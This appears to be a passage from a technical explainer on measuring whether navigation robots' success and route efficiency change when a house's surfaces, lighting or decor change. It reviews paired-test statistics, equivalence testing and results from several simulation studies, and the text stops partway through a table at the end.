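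A large Fréchet distance doesn't imply a loss of efficiency. Two equally short routes on opposite sides of a kitchen table may be more than a metre apart by this measure. A robot can also lose efficiency while the distance stays small. Suppose a robot on a 4-metre route shuffles back 20 centimetres and forward again at ten points. It travels 8 metres, but its path is only 10 centimetres from the direct one by Fréchet distance, because the measure allows progress along the direct path to pause level with the middle of each shuffle. A tester who wants to know about efficiency therefore needs path lengths as well. Valle and colleagues treat a large distance as a potential fault, not as proof that the robot failed.

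### How much does the agent vary when nothing changes?

The tolerance δ in an invariance test allows for agents that don't repeat themselves exactly, and the simplest way to set it is to run the original scene more than once. If the robot's route to the fridge typically varies by 15% between runs in the cream kitchen, a 10% difference in the green one on a single errand means nothing. (Valle and colleagues instead set their tolerances from percentiles of the distances that their tests produced.)

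Results can vary considerably when the same evaluation is repeated. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports ten runs of an experiment in which a VLA model moved objects from a cabinet to a counter in the same simulated scenes. Randomness in the part of the model that generates movements shifted the success rate by 2 to 3%. Srivastava and colleagues evaluated their navigation agents, which take no language, three times in the house that combined all the visual changes. Results for the agents that react directly to each image agreed to within 2 percentage points across the five houses. But an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its surroundings scored 38%, 44% and 50% in three identical evaluations in one of the houses.

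Training also introduces chance. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of SmolVLA learned from the same 50 demonstrations on a low-cost robot arm, each with a different random seed. They succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. An invariance test should therefore run the same trained copy in both scenes, then repeat the comparison with other copies to see whether the result holds for the method or only for one copy.

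If an agent has no randomness, repeated runs in the same scene are identical, so the redecoration must have caused any difference between the two scenes. That doesn't show that green paint in particular makes the agent plan worse, because a tiny change in the image can reverse a close decision between two doors and lead to a very different route. A useful control is a third scene with a change too slight to matter, such as a lamp that is 1% brighter. If that alters the routes as much as the green paint does, the agent is sensitive to small image changes in general.

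Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that two runs match in everything else. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, checked seven robot-arm benchmarks and found that:

- in RoboTwin, the same scene can come with different instructions, and the position of the clutter can depend on how many episodes the program has already run
- in RoboCasa, two runs that start from the same seed can generate different scenes for the same trial
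- LIBERO doesn't fix the version of its physics software, so an update can alter the images that the robot receives

Success checks can create false differences. In one RoboTwin task, the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the check also requires the toe to point a certain way. Removing this unstated requirement raised the original model's success from 65% to 74%, but raised a sped-up version's only from 68% to 69%. Under the old check, a change of wallpaper that led a robot to turn the shoe round would look like a loss of success.

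### Testing paired runs

Each episode of an invariance test is run once in each of two scenes, and the pair of runs falls into one of four groups depending on which runs succeed. The counts below are for MolmoAct2 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Many of the changes in that study were not cosmetic, but the full counts show how the method works.

| | Succeeds with the change | Fails with the change |
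|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the change** | 5,091 | 1,336 |
| **Fails without the change** | 264 | 1,309 |

The change in success is the number of gains minus the number of losses, divided by the number of pairs: (264 − 1,336)/8,000, or −13.4 percentage points. The other 6,400 pairs had the same outcome both times, so each counts as zero.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If the change has no effect on the chance of success, each of these pairs is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A fair coin would practically never give a split as uneven as 1,336 losses out of 1,600.

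Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it removes differences in difficulty between episodes. With these counts, the standard error of the drop, which is its typical error from chance, is about 0.48 points. It would have been 0.69 points if the two success rates had come from unrelated sets of 8,000 episodes. A tester would need roughly twice as many unpaired episodes for the same precision.

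Few invariance tests have 8,000 pairs, and in a small test a drop in success may be chance. Suppose a robot attempts the same 100 errands in two kitchens. In the green kitchen it fails 8 errands that it completed in the other, and completes 2 that it failed there. Success has dropped by 6 points, but 10 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time. With 200 errands, 16 losses and 4 gains, the drop is still 6 points, but the probability of a split at least that uneven falls to 1.2%. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) had a similar problem with 100 paired episodes of kitchen tasks. The full robot system clearly beat the basic one, by 28 points, but the intervals for several single components were so wide that the paper presents those results only as supporting evidence.

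McNemar's test can miss a real change in behaviour. If a robot fails 15 errands in the second kitchen that it completed in the first, and completes 15 others that it had failed, its success rate stays the same and the test shows no significant difference. But if two runs in the cream kitchen differ in only 4 errands, a difference of 30 between kitchens means the robot is clearly reacting to the paint. A tester can check whether behaviour changed at all by comparing the number of errands with different outcomes between scenes with the number between repeats of one scene.

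The test also leaves out path length. For the episodes solved in both scenes, a tester can take the logarithm of the new path length divided by the old one, so that a doubled route and a halved one cancel out, and average it over episodes. If the paint has no effect, either run in a pair could equally well carry the label "green". A computer can therefore swap the labels at random within pairs and recalculate the average, thousands of times. The share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

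### More runs or more scenes?

Repeating a test with new random seeds measures only part of the uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of VLMs, ran one model three times and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on every task measured. It warns against using this figure to compare models, because all three runs used the same questions, and the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty. In an invariance test, the choice of houses and paint corresponds to the choice of questions, so even a thousand runs in one kitchen would give a precise estimate only for that kitchen.

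The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. The computer draws a new sample from the real results, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the effect, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the recalculated effects. The interval reflects variation only in whatever was resampled. Srivastava and colleagues resampled the training seeds within each of their five houses, so their intervals show how much the results might shift with newly trained agents in those same houses, but not in other houses.

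Repainting the walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success by 9 points in one house and by 58 in another, with a mean drop of 28 across the five houses. Treating these as a random sample of possible houses gives a 95% interval from about 4 to 53 points. There is almost certainly an effect, but its size in a sixth house is hard to predict from only five. To cover new houses, the bootstrap should first draw houses and then draw seeds or episodes within each one. With only five houses, even that tends to give intervals that are too narrow, and more training runs wouldn't help much.

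### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show invariance

In the smaller invented test above, a drop of 6 points wasn't statistically significant, but the same drop was significant with twice as many errands. The smaller test therefore doesn't show that the paint has no effect on the robot's plan efficiency. A small or noisy test rarely finds a significant difference, even when a real one exists, so if a non-significant result counted as proof of invariance, a tester could get a pass by running fewer episodes.

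Srivastava and colleagues compared how much success two of their agents lost when materials, lighting, sky and objects changed. The agent trained on images with randomly altered colours lost 6 points less than the other, with a 95% interval from −2 to 14. Because the interval includes both zero and 14 points, the data can't show whether the training made no difference or gave a substantial benefit.

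To show that nothing important changed, a tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the tester must choose a margin, which is the largest change that would be too small to matter. The tester then tries to rule out both a loss and a gain bigger than that margin, usually by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that all of it lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to 2 passes, but intervals from −2 to 14 and from −9 to 9 fail, even though both include zero.

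Meeting this standard can take many runs. Suppose the paint has no effect, but the robot's own randomness gives the two runs in a pair different outcomes 10% of the time. The tester then needs about 340 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points. If the outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, the tester needs about 1,030.

A claim that plan efficiency is invariant needs a second margin, for path length or steps, such as 5%, measured on the episodes solved in both scenes. It also needs the test on success, because otherwise an agent could pass by failing every errand on which it would have taken a detour.

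### A worked case: indoor lighting

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, tested language-guided agents in AI2-THOR under different lighting. They first ran SPOC, a model that learned to navigate by imitating shortest paths, on the same 200 object-finding episodes at 21 brightness levels, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Its success rate varied with no steady trend, and the best and worst levels were nearly ten points apart. Li and colleagues concluded that even moderate changes in lighting can affect how such agents navigate.

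A ten-point gap between the highest and lowest of 21 results exaggerates any random variation. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error for 200 independent episodes is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points. The highest of 21 independent results will on average be 3.8 standard errors above the lowest, or about 13 points. If Li and colleagues had drawn fresh episodes for each level, a ten-point gap would have been slightly smaller than chance alone would produce on average.

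Every level used the same episodes, however, which makes the gap expected from chance smaller, because only episodes that SPOC could either solve or fail add to the differences between levels. The table shows the gap that chance would produce if SPOC had a 50% chance of solving some episodes and the rest always came out the same.

| Episodes that are a coin toss | Average gap between the best and worst of 21 levels |
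|---|---|
| 200 | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 60 | 7 points |
| 20 | 4 points |
| 0 | 0 points |

Whether ten points is surprising therefore depends on how repeatable SPOC is. Running it 21 times at one brightness and looking at the gap would test this directly, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so. Their later results give failures as a percentage of the episodes that SPOC solved in normal light, and working back to whole episodes suggests that it solved between about 99 and 106 of the 200 on different occasions. With that much variation, chance would produce a gap of 5 or 6 points across 21 levels. Lighting probably explains some of the rest, but this estimate comes from only about ten runs, and a chance gap close to ten points is still possible. The levels also include 0, where the lamp is off, and a drop there would be a response to missing information, not to decor.

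Li and colleagues then looked for the lighting that did the most damage in each episode. They tested SPOC and FLaRe, a version of SPOC with further training by trial and error. For comparison, they also tried random lighting and searched for the most harmful wall textures. These are the results for finding objects:

| Condition | SPOC: solved episodes that now fail | SPOC: average steps | FLaRe: solved episodes that now fail | FLaRe: average steps |
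|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lighting | – | 115 | – | 104 |
| Random steady brightness | 23% | 129 | 12% | 122 |
| Worst steady brightness found | 60% | 131 | 47% | 154 |
| Worst pattern of switching the lamp on and off | 96% | 234 | 53% | 186 |
| Worst wall textures found | 55% | 137 | 38% | 150 |

The average step count includes failed episodes, in which a lost agent may wander for a long time before it stops, but Li and colleagues read its rise as a loss of efficiency. At the worst steady brightness, SPOC failed in about 64 episodes that it had solved before, and its average over all 200 rose by 16 steps. If each of those failures took 49 steps more than the earlier success, they would account for the whole rise, and the successful routes might not have changed. The average can also fall when an agent fails more often. When FLaRe had to visit every room in a house, the worst steady brightness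 made it fail 57% of the episodes it had solved, but its average fell from 196 steps to 181. The study shows that lighting can make these agents fail, but not whether it lengthens their routes when they succeed.

The share of solved episodes that now fail can also mislead, because it counts losses but not gains. SPOC solved some episodes by luck the first time and would have failed them on a second try under the same lighting. Such episodes must account for part of the 23% under random lighting.

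Average-case sensitivity is how much performance drops over the range of lighting that a robot is likely to meet, while worst-case sensitivity is how much it drops when the most harmful lighting is chosen separately for each episode. For SPOC, every brightness level in the first experiment was within about ten points of the best one, yet choosing the most harmful level for each episode caused failures in 60% of the solved episodes. This is possible because different episodes can fail at different levels. Someone buying a household robot would mostly care about the average. The worst case matters more where one failure could hurt someone, or where somebody else controls the lights.

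Chance inflates a worst-case result much more than an average. An agent might solve an episode 80% of the time whatever the lighting. If the tester tries ten brightness levels and counts the episode as broken when the agent fails at any of them, the episode will count as broken 89% of the time. The proper control is to run the episode as many times in normal light and count failures in the same way. Only the excess over that control is evidence that the lighting caused failures.

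## Do navigation agents still find their goal in a redecorated house?

Navigation agents usually still find their goal when the lamps or ornaments change, but much less often when the wall, floor and ceiling materials change. Srivastava and colleagues tested agents in ProcTHOR houses and found that new surface materials cut average success from 94% to 66%, even though the shortest route to the goal stayed the same. The agents received images but no language as input, and each had learned to find one object in one house.

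### Eight kinds of agent, each trained in one house

Srivastava and colleagues trained eight types of agent in each of five houses, using five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 200 trained agents. Each agent was trained for 300,000 steps in the original house. The researchers then ran it, without further training, from the same 25 start poses in the original house and in every changed version.

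The types differ in how they interpret images and how they choose actions:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation, a method of learning by trial and error) picks each action directly from the current image, with a small network that learns to interpret images from scratch.
- **PPO+Aug** is the same agent, trained on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- **PPO+MAE** gets its description of each image from a large network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and that stays frozen while the agent learns to navigate.
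- **PPO+I-JEPA** uses a frozen network of the same design that had learned to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts instead of their pixels.
- **PPO+DINOv2** uses a larger frozen network, trained on more pictures to give matching descriptions of different views of the same picture.
- **DreamerV3** learns a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and trains it partly by reconstructing the camera images.
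- **TD-MPC2** learns a world model that predicts rewards without reconstructing images, and plans by comparing many short sequences of actions.
- **TD-MPC2+DINOv2** plans in the same way but sees through the frozen DINOv2 network.

The table gives success rates for the changes that did the most harm, and for all the changes together.

| Agent | Original house | New surfaces | New goal object | New sky | Everything changed |
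|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 59% | 58% | 75% | 29% |
| PPO+Aug | 93% | 59% | 78% | 87% | 34% |
| PPO+MAE | 92% | 47% | 87% | 86% | 25% |
| PPO+I-JEPA | 89% | 53% | 82% | 90% | 37% |
| PPO+DINOv2 | 92% | 72% | 90% | 91% | 66% |
| DreamerV3 | 91% | 71% | 98% | 91% | 67% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 75% | 98% | 93% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2+DINOv2 | 99% | 89% | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| Average | 94% | 66% | 86% | 89% | 49% |

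(The goal-object column covers the four houses where a replacement was available. Five of the 25 DreamerV3 agents never learned the original house. The last column includes them and the others don't.)

On average, the remaining changes reduced success only slightly. Success was 92% under new lighting, 90% with new versions of the other objects and 94% with added clutter. The clutter result is weak evidence because the added objects were barely visible in most houses.

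New surfaces were the most harmful single change for every type except PPO. No single house accounts for this. When any one of the five houses is left out, new surfaces still cause an average drop of 21 to 33 points, and no other single change causes a drop of more than 10.

### When only the goal object changes

PPO did as badly with a new goal object as with new surfaces. In the house where the goal is a fridge, putting a different fridge in the same place cut its success rate from 94% to 33%. TD-MPC2 still succeeded 99% of the time, so the slightly longer walk to the new fridge can't explain the drop. In the failed episodes, PPO never got close to the fridge with it in view. These agents don't have to signal that they have arrived, so PPO didn't fail because it couldn't tell when to stop.

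Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison in houses that already had new surfaces, lighting, sky and other objects. Adding a new goal object there lowered PPO's success from 37% to 17% and PPO+Aug's from 38% to 23%, while no other type of change shifted success by more than 9 points. They conclude that PPO had learned to recognize one particular 3D model of the goal, such as a specific fridge, rather than fridges in general.

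### A big change in the picture can be harmless

The amount a redecoration changes the images does not reliably predict how much it harms an agent. In one of the houses where the goal was a bed, the new bed shifted the mix of colours by only 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, but PPO's success rate fell by 41 points. The new surfaces shifted the colours by 71, and its success rate fell by 14 points.

Comparing the new surfaces across houses gives a similar picture, this time averaged over all eight agent types:

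| House: goal and number of floor positions | Colour shift | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, 128 | 23.6 | 94% | 83% |
| Bed, 162 | 70.7 | 94% | 62% |
| Fridge, 380 | 8.3 | 96% | 87% |
| Bed, 460 | 26.8 | 90% | 32% |
| Television, 681 | 8.5 | 94% | 63% |

Success fell by 9 points in the fridge house and 31 in the television house, although their colours changed by almost the same amount. House size doesn't explain the pattern either, since the fridge house had the smallest drop but is in the middle of the size range.

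Srivastava and colleagues also ranked the changed versions of each house by how much the colours shifted and by how much the success rate fell. The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But most of this agreement arises because new surfaces tend to cause both the largest colour shifts and the largest drops in success. The correlation was only 0.11 among the versions with new surfaces and 0.37 among the others. Comparing images pixel by pixel gave a higher overall correlation, 0.86, because it keeps some information about where the image changed. However, it doesn't show whether the changed pixels belong to the goal or to another object, such as a vase.

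The kind of colour change mattered too. The new lighting and the new sky shifted the colours by similar amounts on average, 5.6 and 5.4, but PPO's performance barely changed under the new lighting and fell 19 points under the new sky. The sky's effect on colour balance may explain the drop, because PPO+Aug, which had trained with altered hues, lost only 6 points.

### Single changes don't predict the combination

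PPO's losses from the separate changes add up to 94 points, but it loses only 64 when all the changes are made at once. Some of the gap arises because new paint and a new sky may each make the agent fail the same episode, so the sum counts that failure twice.

For TD-MPC2 the error went the other way. Its losses from the single changes added up to 34 points, but its combined loss was 45. The gap was clearest in the television house, where single-factor tests alone would have given little reason to worry about the agent. No single change there lowered its success by more than 12 points or took it below 86%. With all the changes together, it succeeded about a third of the time. If each change had independently spoiled its own share of episodes, success would have stayed near 80%.

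### Do pretrained image networks or altered training images help?

The frozen DINOv2 network helped both agents that used it. TD-MPC2+DINOv2 still succeeded 96% of the time after new clutter, lighting, sky and objects, and dropped to 83% only when the surfaces changed as well. PPO fell at almost every step of the same sequence, from 94% to 93%, 71%, 44% and 29%. But frozen networks don't always help, since PPO+MAE and PPO+I-JEPA coped worse with new surfaces than plain PPO did.

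It's hard to say which feature makes an agent robust, because most of the agents differ from each other in several ways. TD-MPC2+DINOv2 differs from TD-MPC2 in its image network, its image resolution and the number of recent images it receives, and from PPO+DINOv2 in its learning method and size. Only two pairs differ in a single respect: PPO and PPO+Aug, and PPO+MAE and PPO+I-JEPA. When the surfaces, lighting and sky changed, TD-MPC2+DINOv2 kept a larger share of its original success than each of the other seven types, by 11 to 52 points. Every difference was statistically significant, but Srivastava and colleagues chose these comparisons after seeing how well the agent had done, which makes the significance tests less convincing.

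Even this agent had trouble in one house, which had 460 floor positions. New surfaces alone cut its success rate there from 100% to 70%, and all the changes together cut it to 50% or less.

Altering the colours of training images (PPO+Aug) helped at first, but the benefit faded. Halfway through training, PPO+Aug succeeded in 47% of episodes in houses with new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects, against 27% for PPO. By the end, PPO+Aug succeeded in 35% and PPO in 29%, a difference that may be chance. The second half of training made PPO+Aug worse in these houses even as its success in the original house rose from 84% to 93%. When only the surfaces changed, both agents ended at 59%, so the altered images made no difference. One likely reason is that the alterations shift the colours of the whole picture together, whereas redecorating can turn one wall green and leave the next white, or replace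 plain paint with brick.

### What these success rates leave out

The results apply most directly to a robot that has learned its way around one home that is then redecorated. They don't show how an agent would perform in a home it has never seen or when searching for many different things. Missing landmarks may account for some of the loss. Each house was repainted only once, so the 58-point drop could be due to the house itself or to an unlucky choice of materials.

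Most of these agents also trained with decor that never varied, so they were not trained to ignore it. *ProcTHOR* (2022) gives objects new materials in about 80% of episodes as part of its ordinary training procedure. An agent trained this way may depend less on any particular appearance.

For plan efficiency, the larger gap is that Srivastava and colleagues report only success rates, with no SPL values in the main text or the appendices. Their test of success is also lenient. The 128 floor positions in the smallest house cover only about 8 square metres, so an agent with 200 steps and no need to announce its arrival could wander over much of that area and find the bed by luck. PPO still succeeded 79% of the time there with everything changed, but the success rate would be the same whether it walked straight to the bed or circled the room several times first.

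### When wall colour gives away the room

One study does report path efficiency for a purely cosmetic change. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) changed only the wall colours and tested their agents in floor plans the agents had never seen, so memorised positions can't explain the results.

The 20 three-room training houses came from ProcTHOR's collection and had red walls in every kitchen, green in every bedroom and blue in every living room. To limit other clues, the houses had no windows or wall decorations, and all objects of a type shared the same 3D model. The agent, EmbCLIP, processes images with a frozen version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Its only instruction is the name of one of nine goal objects, such as a fridge or an alarm clock. To succeed, it must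 declare that it has finished within 500 steps, while the object is visible and within about a metre.

The testers then used five new floor plans, with 1,080 episodes for each number of repainted rooms. Repainting only the room that held the goal cut success from 68% to 30% and SPL from 0.39 to 0.13. SPL divided by success rate, which gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, fell from 0.57 to 0.43. EmbCLIP therefore seems to have taken longer routes even when it succeeded. Confirming this would require comparing the episodes it solved under both colour schemes, but average efficiency would have risen if the agent had merely started failing the episodes that need a long search.

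The agent failed in different ways depending on whether the colour it expected was missing or had moved to another room. Suppose it is looking for a bed and has learned that beds are in green rooms. If no room is green, it searches much of the house, which makes the episode long. If the living room is now green, it goes straight there, finds a sofa and ends the episode. Hoftijzer and colleagues call this second kind of change deceptive. Deceptive changes lowered success the most but made episodes shorter, so a low step count was a sign of worse performance here.

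Hoftijzer and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no changes to the simulator. CLIP describes pictures and phrases in the same numerical form, so they could take the difference between its descriptions of "red wall" and "blue wall" and add it to the description of what the agent saw. During training, a blue living room then sometimes reached the agent as something closer to a red one. They tested this on a weaker variant of EmbCLIP that was easier to modify:

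| Agent | Walls of the goal's room | Success | SPL | Efficiency among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant without the remedy | as in training | 45% | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Variant without the remedy | repainted | 14% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Variant with the remedy | as in training | 39% | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Variant with the remedy | repainted | 30% | 0.12 | 0.40 |

(The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so the 0.29 could be anything from about 0.24 to 0.33.) The remedy prevented most of the loss in both success and efficiency, but it made performance somewhat worse in the familiar colours. It also relied on the researchers knowing which cue was the problem.

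This was a deliberately extreme case. Wall colour always identified the room in the training houses, which is true of few real homes. The experiment shows that repainting can reduce efficiency when an agent relies on colour, but it doesn't estimate how much repainting an ordinary house would reduce a typical agent's efficiency.

### Do agents that follow instructions react in the same way?

There is less evidence for language-guided agents. In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) studied why agents that follow written routes do worse in buildings they haven't trained in. Their agent succeeded 56.1% of the time in training buildings and 47.5% in new ones. When they blanked out the images, the figures were 38.5% and 41.0%, so the disadvantage in new buildings disappeared. They also replaced the usual image features, which carry a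 lot of detail about colour and texture, with a rough description of the kinds of thing in view. The agent then succeeded 52.6% of the time in training buildings and 53.3% in new ones.

This suggests that instruction-following agents also depend on the appearance of their training buildings. But the new buildings weren't redecorated copies of the old ones, so the experiment can't quantify the effect of decor. It also measured success rather than path length. The test with blank images shows how well this agent could perform using only the text and the available paths.

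In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) altered the images more directly by masking objects or mirroring the view. Both changes are more than cosmetic, because the agent has to follow instructions such as "turn right" and stop "by the table". They again measured success.

More recent work reports SPL, but changes much more than the decor. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to obey instructions such as "Navigate to the chair" in one simulated room and tested it in another with different textures, lighting, objects and layout. Success fell from 90.4% to 80.5% and SPL from 0.903 to 0.804. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an efficiency above 0.99 among successful runs in both rooms. This is weak evidence of invariance, because the target was already in view and the robot only had to drive to it, which left little scope for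 detours. Most failures were collisions. A test of efficiency needs a task in which the agent has to search or choose between routes.

Tests of agents without language often mix several changes too. *RL-ViGen* (2023) includes agents that look for the place shown in a photograph, and alters the appearance and lighting of scanned buildings. It reports success rates over ten attempts in each of ten altered scenes. *ReCoRe* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) combines unfamiliar textures with unfamiliar houses for agents that travel to a given coordinate.

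Li and colleagues came closest to a materials test for language-guided agents when they searched for harmful wall textures. Their results cover the worst case, so they don't show how a normal repaint affects successful routes.

*EnvEdit* (2022) restyles images of the buildings that instruction-following agents move through, and can change the style while keeping the objects the same. It uses the restyled images as extra training data, but they could also provide a better test. A tester could give an agent the same instructions in the original and restyled buildings, leave out any that mention a changed colour or material, and compare path lengths on the routes it completes in both.

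## Does lighting lengthen the routes of language-guided navigation agents?

Dim light makes some language-guided navigation agents fail much more often, but there is little evidence that it lengthens the routes they still complete. Several studies report both success and SPL under different lighting, and extra failures usually account for most of any drop in SPL. The clearest evidence of longer routes comes from agents given goal coordinates instead of language instructions.

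### One robot under three kinds of light

VLN-PE, the platform on which Wang, Xia and colleagues relit their scanned buildings, simulates the robot's body, so the robot has to walk and can get stuck or fall over. The lighting test used a humanoid robot. The researchers left out routes with stairs because its walking software couldn't handle them reliably, which left 1,347 episodes in buildings the agents hadn't trained in.

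They compared three agents:

- **NaVid** is a VLM with 7 billion parameters. It watches the video from a colour camera and writes its next move as text, for example how far to go forward. The researchers used the published version without further training.
- **CMA** (cross-modal attention) is a much smaller network, with about 36 million parameters. It gets colour images and depth images, which record how far away each point is, and chooses one small movement at a time.
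- **RDP** (recurrent diffusion policy) also gets colour and depth. It predicts the next eight points on its path, follows four of them and then predicts again.

Each agent was tested under the day and night settings of the disc-shaped lamp and with the robot's own lamp. The night setting was 6% as bright as the day setting, and the robot's lamp could cause reflections on the wall ahead and leave the sides darker.

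These are the results in the unfamiliar buildings. The last column isn't in the study; it is SPL divided by the success rate.

| Agent | Light | Came close to the goal | Success | SPL | Efficiency among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Day | 27.32% | 22.42% | 0.186 | 0.83 |
| NaVid | Night | 12.47% | 9.95% | 0.090 | 0.91 |
| NaVid | Robot's lamp | 14.27% | 11.17% | 0.093 | 0.84 |
| CMA | Day | 31.33% | 18.78% | 0.146 | 0.78 |
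| CMA | Night | 30.49% | 17.37% | 0.153 | 0.88 |
| CMA | Robot's lamp | 29.02% | 17.04% | 0.153 | 0.90 |
| RDP | Day | 34.06% | 21.98% | 0.164 | 0.75 |
| RDP | Night | 29.40% | 22.27% | 0.172 | 0.77 |
| RDP | Robot's lamp | 30.87% | 22.78% | 0.162 | 0.71 |

NaVid succeeded less than half as often at night, and its SPL halved. It also came close to the goal less than half as often, so it mostly failed to find the way rather than to stop at the right place. But its efficiency on successful runs rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so the extra failures account for the whole fall in SPL.

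Efficiency among successes was also higher at night than by day for CMA and RDP. In the buildings used for training, it was higher at night for all three agents, rising from 0.81 to 0.84 for NaVid, from 0.76 to 0.82 for CMA and from 0.73 to 0.77 for RDP.

### Why this doesn't show that dim light improves routes

NaVid completed 302 of the 1,347 routes by day and 134 at night, so the average efficiency of its completed routes may have risen only because it failed on the harder ones at night. If all 134 were among the 302, and NaVid took the same paths on them by day and at night, the other 168 routes must have had an average efficiency of 0.77 by day, which is quite plausible.

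The same averages are also compatible with longer routes. NaVid might have completed those 134 routes by the shortest path in daylight and taken detours at night, which would lower its efficiency on them from 1.00 to 0.91. The published figures would be identical if the 168 lost routes had averaged 0.69 by day. At the other extreme, efficiency on the 134 could have risen from as little as 0.61. Choosing between these possibilities would require the path lengths of individual episodes in both kinds of light. (The lighting study by Li and colleagues has the same gap.)

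CMA's SPL rose slightly at night while its success rate fell, so its results need a different explanation. Losing difficult routes can't raise SPL, since every lost success removes a positive amount from the sum. CMA must have taken more direct paths on some routes or completed some that it had failed by day. This may be due to chance, since CMA completed only 19 fewer routes at night, about the difference that chance would typically produce between two separate sets of 1,347 episodes. Wang, Xia and colleagues don't report repeated runs, which would show how much CMA varies on the same routes.

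In 70% of episodes, NaVid also turned on the spot near the goal for more than 25 steps before stopping. SPL doesn't count these turns, and the lighting results don't include step counts, so they can't show whether NaVid turned for longer at night.

Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the steadier results of CMA and RDP to their depth images, which provide information about the building when the colour image is poor. That is plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, such as CMA and RDP having trained on data from the platform when NaVid hadn't. Night at 6% of daytime brightness may also be too dark to count as a cosmetic change, since NaVid may have been unable to see a doorway that the instructions mentioned.

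### Darkened pictures in place of darkened rooms

*NavTrust* covers more agents, but it alters the camera images rather than the lighting in the room. It compares seven agents on clean and corrupted input. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav follow written routes, while VLFM, WMNav, L3MVN and PSL look for a named object. To imitate poor light, *NavTrust* applies a mask that darkens some parts of each image more than others. A second version adds the grain that camera sensors produce in low light.

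A mask only roughly simulates dim lighting. It darkens parts of the image rather than parts of the room, so the dark areas may not stay on the same furniture when the robot turns. It also can't create new shadows or highlights. The test therefore shows how agents perform when images are darkened, which is only one effect of a change in lighting.

Low light with added grain did the most harm to agents that use only colour images. Success fell by about 29% for NaVid on one set of routes and by 31% for PSL. VLFM's success rate changed by at most a couple of points. It builds its map from depth images and uses a separate, pretrained VLM to judge which direction looks promising, so a dark picture affects only part of the system.

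*NavTrust* also averages the results over eight kinds of image damage. Only two of these are low light. Five are camera faults (motion blur, poor focus, dirt on the lens, an obstruction in front of it and lost frames), and one is lens flare, which a bright lamp can cause but which occurs inside the camera. The table shows how much of each agent's original performance remained on average. The last column, which is the second column divided by the first, is an average of how much efficiency among successes remained, with more weight on the kinds of damage that the agent handled best.

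| Agent | Success retained | SPL retained | Efficiency among successes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Uni-NaVid | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| NaVid | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.03 |

These results are hard to reconcile with *NavTrust*'s statement that successful agents typically take longer paths on damaged images. The only evidence it cites is a figure mapping example routes by ETPNav, one of the seven agents. The maps show that detours happen, but not how often. The *NavTrust* website shows routes by VLFM, NaVid, Uni-NaVid and WMNav, again without path lengths.

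VLFM's routes can have become only slightly longer, assuming that it solved no episodes with damaged images that it had failed with clean ones. The episodes it solved with damaged images produced 94% of its original SPL. With clean images, those same episodes produced at most all of it, so their efficiency fell by at most 6% on average. For NaVid and Uni-NaVid, the same reasoning allows a fall of up to 36%, so their routes could have become much longer.

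ETPNav's routes do seem to have become less direct when the damage affected its depth images. It kept 87% of its success rate but only 79% of its SPL, so its successful routes kept about 91% of their efficiency. WMNav kept 87% of its success rate and 86% of its SPL. Neither result involved lighting. *NavTrust* suggests that ETPNav's routes became less efficient because it chooses the points it walks to from depth images alone.

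There is one direct example of a longer plan in low light. On a real robot in a robotics lab, ETPNav and Uni-NaVid each reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. With dark, grainy images, ETPNav needed 50 steps and Uni-NaVid failed. This was a single task, and because the step count includes turns, the distance may not have doubled.

Results for newer agents also suggest that lighting should be reported separately from camera faults. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two VLM-based agents, StreamVLN and JanusVLN. Changes in lighting or camera height typically lowered both success and SPL by around 10%. If the two fell by similar proportions, route efficiency in successful runs stayed about the same. Motion blur was far more harmful, cutting StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3% and JanusVLN's SPL from 0.568 to 0.042.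 Averaging the lighting and blur results would therefore greatly overstate how sensitive these agents are to lighting.

### When the target is already in view

Subedi and colleagues had their robot drive to a visible target in an unfamiliar room, and they changed the brightness of the room itself. They tested three versions, each with a different pretrained network for interpreting images and text. Each cell gives success, then SPL.

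| Light | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 53.8%, 0.537 | 64.6%, 0.643 | 70.9%, 0.704 |
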